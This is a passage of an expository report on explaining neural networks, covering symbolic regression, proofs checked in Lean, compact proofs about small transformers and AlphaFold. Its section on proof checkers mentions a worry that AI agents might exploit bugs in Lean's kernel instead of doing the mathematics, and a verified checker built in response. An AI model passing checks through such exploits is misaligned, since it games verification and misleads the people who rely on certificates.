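Better models also can't find a short program when none exists. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write the weights of a network that recognizes handwritten digits, without giving it any images. Its networks classified about 50% of digits correctly, compared with 97% for a trained network of the same size. Astra had to describe each digit in terms of shapes such as strokes and loops, and those descriptions missed much of the variation in people's handwriting. A trained network may capture that variation with thousands of small adjustments that no short program can replace. If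 much of what a language model has learned is like this, an accurate program for the whole model could be almost as long as its list of weights.

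## Benchmarks and rediscoveries in symbolic regression

Symbolic regression is the automatic search for a formula that fits a table of measurements. In ordinary regression, people choose the form of the equation, such as y = ax + b, and the computer finds only the coefficients a and b, whereas in symbolic regression the computer also finds the form. Johannes Kepler did this search by hand, and needed four years and about 40 failed attempts to discover that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse (Udrescu and Tegmark, *AI Feynman*, 2019).

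Machines have since rediscovered many laws of physics this way, and in some studies they extracted the law from a neural network that had learned it from data. Those studies are close precedents for explaining networks, but the researchers had designed the networks so that a formula would be easy to find.

### Error and length

Symbolic regression programs usually store a formula as a tree. The tree for 4.9 × t × t has five nodes: two multiplication signs, the number 4.9, and t twice. The number of nodes is a common measure of a formula's length.

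Suppose somebody drops a stone from a cliff and measures, a little inaccurately, that it has fallen 6, 19, 46 and 78 meters after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. A search might find these formulas for the distance:

| Formula | Nodes | Average error (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1 | 24.8 |
| 16.5t | 3 | 10.0 |
| 4.9t² | 5 | 1.0 |
| 4.86t² + 0.8 | 7 | 0.9 |
| −1.5t³ + 16t² − 24.5t + 16 | 13 | 0 |

Each formula is more accurate but longer than the ones above it. Researchers call such a list a Pareto front. The last formula fits perfectly because its four adjustable constants are enough to match any four measurements. It has fitted the measurement errors along with the law, and it predicts that after 10 seconds the stone will be 129 meters above the point where it was dropped.

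Somebody still has to choose a formula from the list. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, chose the one with the highest value of

score = (ln(previous error) − ln(new error)) / nodes added

Here 16.5t scores 0.45, 4.9t² scores 1.15 and 4.86t² + 0.8 scores 0.05, so the rule selects 4.9t², the right law. The perfect fit would get an infinite score, so the rule is useful only when there are more measurements than constants.

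The choice between formulas can be close. Among the candidates that Cranmer and colleagues list for one simulated inverse-square force, a formula that leaves out one of the force's two directions scores 0.44 under the rule, and a longer formula that includes both scores 0.42.

### Evolving formulas or splitting the problem

With an alphabet of 15 symbols, there are about 2 × 10¹⁵ strings of 13 symbols. Many are not valid formulas, but the constants in the valid ones can take any value. *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard* (Virgolin and Pissis, 2022) gave the first proof that the search is NP-hard. As with circuits, this result concerns the worst case, and many real laws are short enough to find.

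The most common method is genetic programming, which imitates natural selection. Eureqa, a commercial program, made it popular among scientists, and PySR is a free successor, described in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023). PySR repeatedly draws 12 formulas at random from a population, usually selects the best, copies it with a random change, and discards the oldest formula in the population. Sometimes it swaps branches between two formulas instead. For example, replacing the 16.5 in 16.5 × t with the branch 4.9 × t would give 4.9 × t × t, the right law for the falling stone. PySR also periodically simplifies the formulas and tunes their constants. By default, 40 populations of 1,000 formulas evolve side by side and exchange members.

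A genetic search can get stuck on a formula that is fairly accurate but has the wrong form. For example, if the correct formula is a ratio, its numerator and denominator may each fit the data badly alone, so the search discards both before it can combine them.

AI Feynman, Udrescu and Tegmark's program, tries to break the problem into smaller ones. It first trains a neural network on the data, so that it can estimate the unknown function f at points nobody measured. Then it looks for symmetries. If adding the same amount to x₁ and x₂ never changes the output, only their difference matters, and one variable can replace two. It also tests whether f is the product of a function of x₁ and a function of x₂. If so, then for any constants c₁ and c₂,

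f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) × f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂)

AI Feynman tests whether a function is the product of a factor in x₁ and a factor in x₂ by checking whether f(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁, c₂) f(c₁, x₂) / f(c₁, c₂), where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Suppose both constants are 1, x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 4. For f = x₁²(x₂ + 1), the left side is 45 and the right side is 18 × 5 / 2, so they match. For f = x₁ + x₂, the left side is 7 and the right side is 10, so the function fails the test. When a function passes, AI Feynman can look for its two factors separately.

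The program found Newton's law of gravitation this way, starting from nine variables (the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates). Matching the physical units on both sides of the equation reduced them to six, and two symmetries reduced those to four. The function then split into two factors simple enough to fit with polynomials.

### Rediscovering known laws

Udrescu and Tegmark tested AI Feynman on 100 equations from *The Feynman Lectures on Physics*, each with 100,000 rows of computer-generated data. AI Feynman found all 100, and Eureqa found 71. But they had tuned the program on these equations, so the better test is a set of 20 harder ones they chose afterward. AI Feynman found 18 of those and Eureqa found three.

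Udrescu and Tegmark also tested AI Feynman on a collection of functions that other researchers had assembled more or less arbitrarily. Its success rate was only 67%, against 49% for Eureqa. They attribute the drop to a lack of the symmetries and separable parts that are common in physics. Nobody knows which of these collections is more like the functions inside a large neural network.

The choice of variables and symbols also greatly affected how long a search took. AI Feynman failed on one equation about electric charges because its exhaustive search would have taken about 100 times the age of the universe. The equation contained 4π, which took seven symbols to write. In units that absorb the 4π, and with a symbol for squaring, the search would have been quick.

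Udrescu and Tegmark could still recover most of the Feynman equations after adding random errors of 0.01% to the data, but fewer than half with errors of 1%. The data are also easier to work with than a scientist's because, as Cranmer points out, they include physical constants as known inputs. Scientists originally had to discover those constants along with the laws. SRBench, a widely used benchmark from 2021, includes the Feynman equations and a set of equations for systems that change over time. Cranmer praises its careful comparison of methods but objects that nearly all its formulas are synthetic and that its noise is unrealistically regular.

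Cranmer's own benchmark contains nine laws that scientists first found in data, and it uses the original measurements where they were easy to get. Each of six programs had five attempts at each law, and PySR recovered seven of the nine laws every time. The next best program succeeded in 22 of 45 attempts, and two programs based purely on neural networks never succeeded. No program found Planck's law of radiation or the Rydberg formula for the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits. Four of the six never exactly recovered Hubble's law, which is a straight line, from Hubble's noisy 1929 measurements.

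These results probably favor PySR, since Cranmer wrote it and knew best how to run it. Cranmer also judged the formulas by eye and counted a run as a success if the right one appeared anywhere on the Pareto front. A scientist who didn't already know the law would still have had to pick it out from the other formulas on the front.

### Language models that propose equations

Language models can use subject knowledge from their training to propose likely equations. LLM-SR, one of the best-known systems, gives a model a description of the problem, and the model writes a formula as a Python function with blank constants. An optimizer fills in the constants, and LLM-SR adds the most successful formulas to the prompt before the model proposes more.

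A model may remember the answer instead of discovering it from the data. Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-SRBench* that a model's error on the Feynman equations fell sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests it was reciting them. They built a benchmark of 239 problems to prevent this. For 111 of them, they rearranged a known equation to solve for a different variable, and removed any that a model could solve without seeing data. For the other 128, they added invented terms to familiar scientific equations. For example, a chemical reaction rate might include the term kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

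The best system found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. The paper gives 28.1% as the best result on the invented equations, but that figure comes from materials science alone. The best results in the other fields were 25% in biology, 11% in chemistry and 10% in physics.

Fitting the data was much easier than finding the right formula. On the materials problems, 88% of the formulas from LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini were within 10% of the right value at every test point, but only 20% had the right form. A language model judged the form, ignoring the constants, and agreed with human judges on about 95% of a sample.

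Results from 2026 show the same gap. *L2G-SR*, from October, reports better results than earlier methods in all five parts of the benchmark, using two small language models. *RISR* measured how often formulas stayed within 1% and 0.1% of the correct values on the problems with invented terms. LLM-SR met the 1% threshold on 36% of these problems in one setup and 41% in another, but met the 0.1% threshold on only 14% and 18%. A language model searching for formulas without the rest of the RISR system met the 1% threshold on 8% of the problems and the 0.1% threshold on none.

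*Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether formulas had the right form, and added a safeguard because the judge sometimes altered the constants in the correct equation. All the methods it tested scored in single digits. The judge and test setup differed from those used in 2025, so the low scores don't show that the methods have become worse. Many of the published scores come from small models, so they probably understate what the strongest current models could do.

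### Formulas extracted from graph networks

Cranmer and colleagues applied symbolic regression to the parts of a trained network instead of to raw data. They used a graph network, which treats a system as objects with connections between them. For each pair of objects, one small network computes a list of numbers called a message. The graph network sums the messages that reach an object, and a second small network uses the total to predict the object's acceleration. This resembles Newtonian mechanics, where the forces on a body add up to a net force that determines its acceleration.

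The resemblance makes it possible to work out in advance what the messages should contain. Let φ be the function that turns an object's total message into the net force on it. If the predictions are perfect for any number of neighbors, then two neighbors that send messages m₁ and m₂ must satisfy

φ(m₁ + m₂) = φ(m₁) + φ(m₂)

So φ must be linear. If a message also has only as many components as the force, it must equal the force up to a linear transformation, such as a rotation or rescaling.

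Cranmer and colleagues tested this on simulated particles that followed known laws. They trained some networks with unrestricted messages and others with messages restricted in one of three ways. The table covers four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. A 1 in the middle column means that the main numbers in the messages match the true forces perfectly.

| Messages | Match with true forces | Laws recovered |
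|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers, unrestricted | 0.00 to 0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| 2 or 3 numbers, matching the dimensions | 0.95 to 1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, with a penalty on their size | 0.98 to 1.00 in six cases, near 0 in two | 6 of 8 |
| Random noise added, with a penalty on information | 0.19 to 0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The unrestricted networks predicted accelerations about as well as those in the next two rows. They may have represented the forces in a form the method could not read, but nobody could have told from their predictions that extraction would fail. Most networks that researchers want to explain are unrestricted in this sense.

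Dividing the network into parts also made the search feasible. If two unknown functions each have a billion candidates, searching for both at once covers 10¹⁸ combinations, while searching for them separately covers two billion formulas. When the team ran Eureqa directly on data from six particles, it produced a meaningless equation that fitted badly.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, moved from simulations to the solar system. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons). The network also had to learn each body's mass. PySR then tested more than 100 million formulas for the force between two bodies, and Newton's law of gravitation scored highest. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, but the error fell to 1.6% when the team put the formula into the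 network and refitted the masses.

Lemos and colleagues acknowledge how much prior knowledge they built in. They built Newton's second and third laws into the network and trained it on randomly rotated data so that it would treat all directions alike. They expressed distances and forces on logarithmic scales, gave PySR the distance between the bodies as an extra input, and allowed it only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. They also knew the correct formula in advance. Two of the candidate formulas predicted the same orbits, so the team could not use the data to choose between them. They recommend treating such a list of formulas as candidates for further experiments.

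Cranmer and colleagues also tried a problem with no known answer, which was to predict how dense the matter is around clumps of dark matter in a simulated universe. Their extracted formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. It was new to cosmologists, and the team could explain only some of its terms. They then repeated the work without the densest clumps:

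| | Error on clumps like those in training | Error on the densest clumps |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Extracted formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The formula is more useful to a cosmologist than the network because it still works where the network fails. But as an explanation of the network it falls short, because it doesn't reproduce the network's errors on the densest clumps, and an explanation used for safety would have to predict such errors. The team had also fitted the formula's constants to the simulation data instead of the network's outputs. Newton's law likewise predicted the planets' orbits better than the network it came from did.

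### Formulas for parts of language models

Researchers have begun to use symbolic regression on networks closer to language models. MIPS, which extracts programs from small recurrent networks, fits simple formulas to their states. Zhang and colleagues ran PySR on the arithmetic subnetworks of a transformer they had specially designed and got exact formulas such as 2u₁ + u₂. They attribute this success to the design, which gives each subnetwork very few inputs, so PySR has a small space to search.

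*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of groups of language models, used a formula to describe what a small network had learned. PySR fitted the formula to the network's predictions on the same 196 items used to train the network. The fit therefore shows little about how the network would behave on other items, and the study does not use the fit to support any claims about performance.

Neither study extracted a formula from a component of an ordinary language model. A layer of neurons in such a model can take in thousands of numbers, while the largest Feynman equation has nine variables. Because of superposition, features might be better variables than single neurons, but researchers would first have to identify the right features, and many features might affect the same output.

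Much of what a language model has learned may have no short formula, whatever variables are used, just as it may have no short program. A short formula gives the gravitational force between two planets from their masses and the distance between them. But a formula that gave the capital of every country would have to contain the list of capitals, because a capital's name doesn't follow from any small set of numbers about the country.

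## The record of machine-produced mathematical proofs

A proof can be any length, so a machine may be able to prove a fact that has no short formula or explanation. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and other programs checked the proofs. Mathematicians understood one of these results almost completely within a day but hardly understood another at all.

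### How a proof checker works

A proof checker such as Lean reads a proof in which every step names the rule that justifies it. Suppose we want to prove that the sum of two even numbers, a and b, is even:

1. a = 2m and b = 2n, because a and b are even
2. a + b = 2m + 2n, by substitution
3. 2m + 2n = 2(m + n), by the distributive law
4. a + b is twice a whole number, so it is even

For line 3, the checker looks up the distributive law, xy + xz = x(y + z), substitutes 2, m and n for x, y and z, and confirms that the result matches the line. This check doesn't require an explanation of why anyone would take the step.

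The work of checking a proof grows roughly with its length, but the work of finding one can grow much faster. If 20 rules could apply at each step, there would be about 10³⁹ possible 30-step sequences, while checking any one of them would take 30 comparisons. Good mathematicians skip nearly all the bad sequences, but finding a proof is still much harder than checking it. In *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson judged one short human proof to be hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder to find than to fully understand.

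Lean accepts a proof only if a small component, the kernel, has checked it. A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, so Lean's developers advise also running other, independently written checkers. Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that AI models found a spate of such bugs in 2026. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, though Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. In response, Breitner wrote con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

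### Two proofs by large computation

The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries share a color. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 using more than a thousand hours of computer time. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest map that needs five colors. That map couldn't contain a country with only three neighbors, because we could remove that country, color the smaller map with four colors, and give the country a color its neighbors don't use. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that every map must contain at least one of them. A computer then showed that none of the arrangements can occur in a smallest counterexample.

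Other mathematicians later cut the list to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the whole proof that was verified by the proof checker Coq. This removed the remaining doubt about the computer's part. Mathematicians understand the strategy well, but they still have no short explanation of why the list works.

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem asks whether the numbers from 1 to n can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same color. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that this is possible for n = 7,824 but not for n = 7,825. They translated the problem into a logical formula, split it into about a million cases, and ran a SAT solver on 800 processor cores for two days. The resulting proof was about 200 terabytes.

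The number 7,825 is the largest in seven Pythagorean triples, including 625, 7,800, 7,825 and 5,180, 5,865, 7,825. If 625 and 7,800 are both red while 5,180 and 5,865 are both blue, then 7,825 can't be either color without completing a triple of a single color. The theorem implies that every valid coloring of the smaller numbers creates this kind of conflict, with one of the seven remaining pairs all red and another all blue. The 200-terabyte proof establishes that this always happens, but nobody has found an explanation that a person could understand.

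### A counterexample that people explained in a day

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work that led to the answer. Checks in the proof checker Lean appeared the same day, and Ramos and colleagues independently verified the result in another proof checker, Isabelle.

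The conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into a new list using polynomials. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first, so two points can never land in the same place. The counterexample sends x, y and z to these three numbers:

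(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)  
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)  
2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. For example, the last formula at the second point gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), posted the next day, that the map looks like a massive miracle when written this way. Three polynomials of this degree have 360 coefficients between them, but more than 1,300 coefficients of the determinant must be zero, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to find such a map.

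Tao then rebuilt the example from a simple operation, drawing on a geometric explanation that had already emerged. The operation multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Three different pairs give the cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because the linear factor could be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. But if we know that the linear factor's root is near 1, we can tell which factor it is, because a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly. The operation can therefore be undone near any given pair but not overall, which is what a counterexample requires.

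The remaining step is to restrict the pairs to a set equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao found by calculation that one choice works, but had no completely satisfactory geometric reason for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain by other means which products of variables appear in the map. They leave its coefficients as an open problem, but the coefficients follow from Tao's construction, up to simple changes of variable.

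This explanation is nearly complete, and we can use it to answer new questions, such as why the map sends three points to the same point (a cubic has three roots). People could find the explanation quickly because the counterexample was only three lines long and involved familiar objects. The explanation doesn't cover how Claude found the map.

### Two results in complexity theory

Specialists also soon understood the proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis theorem. The theorem implies that, for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't use exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary one. It concerns polynomials whose variables are bits. If such a polynomial has low degree, always stays between 0 and 1, and isn't nearly constant, then at least one bit substantially influences its value. An ordinary computer can therefore imitate a quantum one by repeatedly reading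 whichever bit is now most influential, until the answer is nearly settled.

Human experts had tried and failed to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein withdrew a proof after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma. In November 2026, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. Lean certified the proof, and experts had already gone through the argument and understood it when Aaronson announced the result that month.

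Later that month came the proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. The problem compares two quantities we can compute from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are:

determinant = ad − bc  
permanent = ad + bc

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of a huge number of products, but a shortcut computes the determinant of a table with n rows in only about n³ operations. VP ≠ VNP means that no shortcut using additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a number of operations that grows only polynomially with n.

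Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs on November 23, each with a written paper and a Lean version. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of operations that each proof shows to be necessary. Leaving out constants, they are:

Anthropic: exp((log n)^(4/3))  
OpenAI: exp((log n)^(5/4))

Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they grow only slightly faster. If the constants were 1, Anthropic's bound would not exceed n³ until the table had more than 500 billion rows. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ operations, so the number actually required is still very uncertain.

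The theorem excludes number systems in which 1 + 1 = 0. There, adding and subtracting are the same, so the permanent equals the determinant and the shortcut works. Any correct proof must therefore use a fact that fails in those systems, which gives readers something to look for. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, called VP ≠ VNP the year's most important result in the field "for now". But the proofs were only days old when he and Aaronson wrote about them, too new to judge how well people would come to understand them.

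### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes up to n, and the hypothesis implies that the formula's error is never much larger than √n. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by 38,263, which is less than the square root of a trillion, one million.

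Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on November 20, 2026, after months of work with Claude. The proof was 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after four checks. Experts had vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that the code proved that statement and not a similar one, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that the checker con-leche verified the 61.6-gigabyte exported proof in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads.

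The proof is therefore much more certain than an ordinary published one. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) notes that mathematicians have not had to retract any AI result with a Lean certificate, though they have retracted several without one. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil posted a human attempt at the same problem, a 940-page draft proof by Alessandro Masullo. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it.

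Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted proofs by how well people had digested them and put the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis last, behind two about the equations of fluid flow. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard, whom McBurnett (2026) quotes in *After the heroes*, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson thinks distilling the proof's ideas will probably take years.

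Some of the difficulty may come from the proof's length. Alpöge first put the length of a written version at more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke, gave the real length as about 60,000 pages, and guessed that most of it was unnecessary.

Within a day of the release, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlined the argument in 14 components. Broadly, the proof uses advanced number theory to show that certain sums over primes can't grow too large in one direction. If the hypothesis were false, the sums would have to exceed that limit. This second part is short enough to check separately, assuming the limit holds. Nearly all the difficulty lies in proving the limit, where an outline helps much less.

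The Riemann proof is not an isolated case. OpenAI had released 372 results at once in October, and *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that almost none of them appeared to be understood by anyone yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz found one paper impossible to read without AI help. But when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's model Astra what one part of the construction guaranteed, it assembled an answer from claims scattered through the paper. AI can thus help people understand proofs faster as well as produce them faster, though a Lean certificate doesn't cover a model's explanation of the proof.

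De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something that gives people no insight shouldn't count as a proof. Whether or not we accept that definition, someone who only needs to know that the primes behave as Riemann thought can rely on the certificate. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, describes a common view among mathematicians that proofs were always a proxy for understanding. Like the match percentages on decomp.dev, this proxy worked only while it was nearly impossible to produce the result without understanding it.

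### Stating the right theorem

A checker guarantees only the formal statement, so people have to make sure that the statement means what they intend. Mathematicians had settled this for the Riemann hypothesis before any proof existed, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) report in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Their statement fits on one line:

if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2

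Here ζ is Riemann's zeta function. It has no value at s = 1, but Lean's library must assign it one, so the statement excludes that point to avoid depending on the arbitrary value.

A machine-checked proof can also differ from the written proof it is supposed to verify. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. When the two differ, the Lean proof can be correct even if the written one is wrong. Similarly, an AI system could offer a readable explanation of a neural network alongside a valid proof that doesn't depend on that explanation.

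Hardly anyone has written down the properties they want neural networks to have. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" is easy to formalize, but formalizing "never deceives its users" would require defining deception in terms of text and activations, for every conversation the model might have. Even seL4's developers needed thousands of lines to specify a kernel they had designed themselves.

### Compact proofs about neural networks

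When a property is easy to state, we can use proofs to measure how good an explanation is. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues did this in 2024 with small transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. In the main version, each list holds four numbers from 0 to 63, so there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. They proved that the network is right on at least a certain share of them.

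Running the network on every list proves the exact share, about 99.9%, without any understanding. A shorter proof has to use the network's mechanism. Its single attention head attends mostly to the largest number and copies that number to the output. Suppose we can show that 50 gets at least 90% of the attention whenever the other three numbers are 47 or less. Suppose also that copying 50 favors the right answer by at least 10 points per unit of attention, while the other numbers can favor a wrong answer by at most 20. Then

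0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7

The result is positive, so the network is right on all such lists. This one inequality covers 442,368 of them.

The worst-case calculation gives a weaker guarantee. If a list contains both 50 and 49, the head may divide its attention more evenly, and the calculation may fail even though the network gives the right answer. Such lists don't count toward the proven share. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs. Proofs whose computation grew with the cube of the number of possible values guaranteed an accuracy of about 95% on average. Proofs that took less computation guaranteed about 82%, and those that took the least guaranteed less than half.

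Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of it led to a better guarantee at a given proof length. Unlike the certified circuits described earlier, compact proofs are therefore one of the few automatic checks that test both whether an explanation is faithful and whether it simplifies anything.

Later studies extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues trained networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects and turned their explanation into a proof that ran in about a third of the time of brute force. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Explanations from earlier papers gave no useful guarantee, so the proofs exposed gaps that less demanding tests had missed. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues studied the layer of ordinary neurons in networks that add numbers on a clock face. They found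 that each neuron contributes something like one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under a curve. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without trying every input.

Small irregularities in the weights are the main obstacle to applying the method to larger networks. Suppose 100 of them each shift an output by up to 0.1 in an unpredictable direction. The shifts mostly cancel, so the total is typically around 1 or less, but a proof that treats them separately has to allow for a total of 10. Over many layers these allowances multiply until the guarantee is too loose to be useful. The Alignment Research Center works on estimates instead of proofs partly for this reason.

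AI systems that can write millions of lines of Lean could do much of the work of constructing such proofs, and the limit on length would keep them from succeeding by brute force.

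## The record of protein structure prediction and AI-driven discovery

Biologists can check a predicted protein shape by measuring the real one, though they can't prove that the prediction is right. Decades of these measurements gave AI systems many known answers to learn from, and the best systems now predict most protein shapes about as accurately as experiments measure them. We learn much less from these systems about why a protein takes its shape. AI agents that ran their own research in 2026 had a similar weakness. They could find patterns and write working code, but they did poorly at producing explanations and judging how good those explanations were.

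### What shape, by what forces, along what path

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules of 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) traces the problem of predicting this shape to a 1961 experiment by Christian Anfinsen, which showed that, with important exceptions, the sequence of amino acids contains the information for the shape.

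Ken Dill and colleagues divide the protein folding problem into three questions: what shape a given sequence takes, what balance of forces between its atoms makes that shape stable, and what path the chain follows to reach it so quickly. *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (2025) adopts this scheme.

The path is puzzling because the chain can't be trying shapes at random. Suppose each of 100 links could bend in three ways. The number of possible shapes would be

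3¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁴⁷

A protein chain that tried ten trillion shapes per second would need more than 10²⁷ years to try them all, but real proteins fold in microseconds to several seconds. According to *AI revolutions in biology* (2021), the number of possible shapes is also why biologists thought predicting a structure from the sequence alone was intractable. But a predictor can avoid searching through every shape if it has other information about the final one.

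### How AlphaFold turns a sequence into coordinates

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, gets much of this information from evolution. It searches databases for related proteins in other organisms and lines up their sequences. Suppose positions 12 and 57 touch in the folded protein and have opposite charges that attract each other. A mutation that reverses one charge will usually damage the protein unless another mutation reverses the other. Across many related sequences, the two positions therefore tend to change together, which suggests that they are close.

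The network keeps one table with a row for each related sequence and another with an entry for each pair of positions. Over 48 blocks of layers, it uses each table to update the other. The updates to the second table also combine entries in threes, because if position 12 is close to 57 and 57 is close to 80, then 12 can't be far from 80. The last part of the network treats each amino acid as a rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place over eight steps. It then refines the result by feeding it back through the network, and gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100.

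AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, relies less on related sequences than its predecessor. It starts with a random cloud of atoms and repeatedly adjusts their positions until they form a structure. It can also predict the structure of a protein together with other molecules, such as drugs and DNA, which biologists call co-folding.

DeepMind tested AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a contest that researchers have held every two years since 1994. The organizers collect structures that laboratories have determined but not yet published, and give the contestants only the sequences. Nobody can look up the answers. The main score, GDT, is based on the percentages of amino acids that a prediction puts within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a meter, about the size of a small atom):

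GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

The score is the average of the four percentages, so 70, 90, 98 and 100 give 89.5. Biologists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to experimental results. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 overall and 87.0 on the hardest targets. Two years earlier, the first AlphaFold scored just under 60 on the hardest targets. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 measured structures and, with its partners, has since published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

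These results answer the question about shape for most proteins. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) accepted this, provided that the program has access to the databases and that the protein folds at all. It dismissed as semantics the objection that a solution should bring understanding. But it also listed what AlphaFold 2 left out, including the path to the final shape and how the protein changes when conditions change. A year later, *Decoding an Amino Acid Sequence to Extract Information on Protein Folding* (2022) still described how a protein folds as an unsolved question.

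The objection matters if we want to use AlphaFold as a precedent for explaining neural networks. A chemist who needs a protein's shape can use the prediction without knowing the reason for it, but a complete explanation has to include the reason.

### Proteins with two shapes

AlphaFold might still have learned something about the forces between atoms, even though nobody programmed them in. Researchers have tested this with fold-switching proteins, which can take two stable shapes with the same sequence and often switch between them in response to a signal. A system that had learned the forces well should be able to find both shapes.

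Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, combined more than 280,000 predictions for fold-switching proteins from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The predictions captured the switch for 35% of the proteins whose structures were probably in the training data. About as many further predictions, for seven proteins outside the training data, captured the switch for only one.

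Schafer and Porter, two of the same researchers, then tried to find out where the successes came from. In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations* (2024), they tested CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2 trained on fewer structures, on eight fold-switching proteins whose second shapes AlphaFold 2 seemed to have memorized. CFold accurately and confidently predicted only one second shape that it hadn't seen in training. This is good evidence that the training data mattered, though eight proteins are a small sample, and a network trained on less data may also be worse in other ways.

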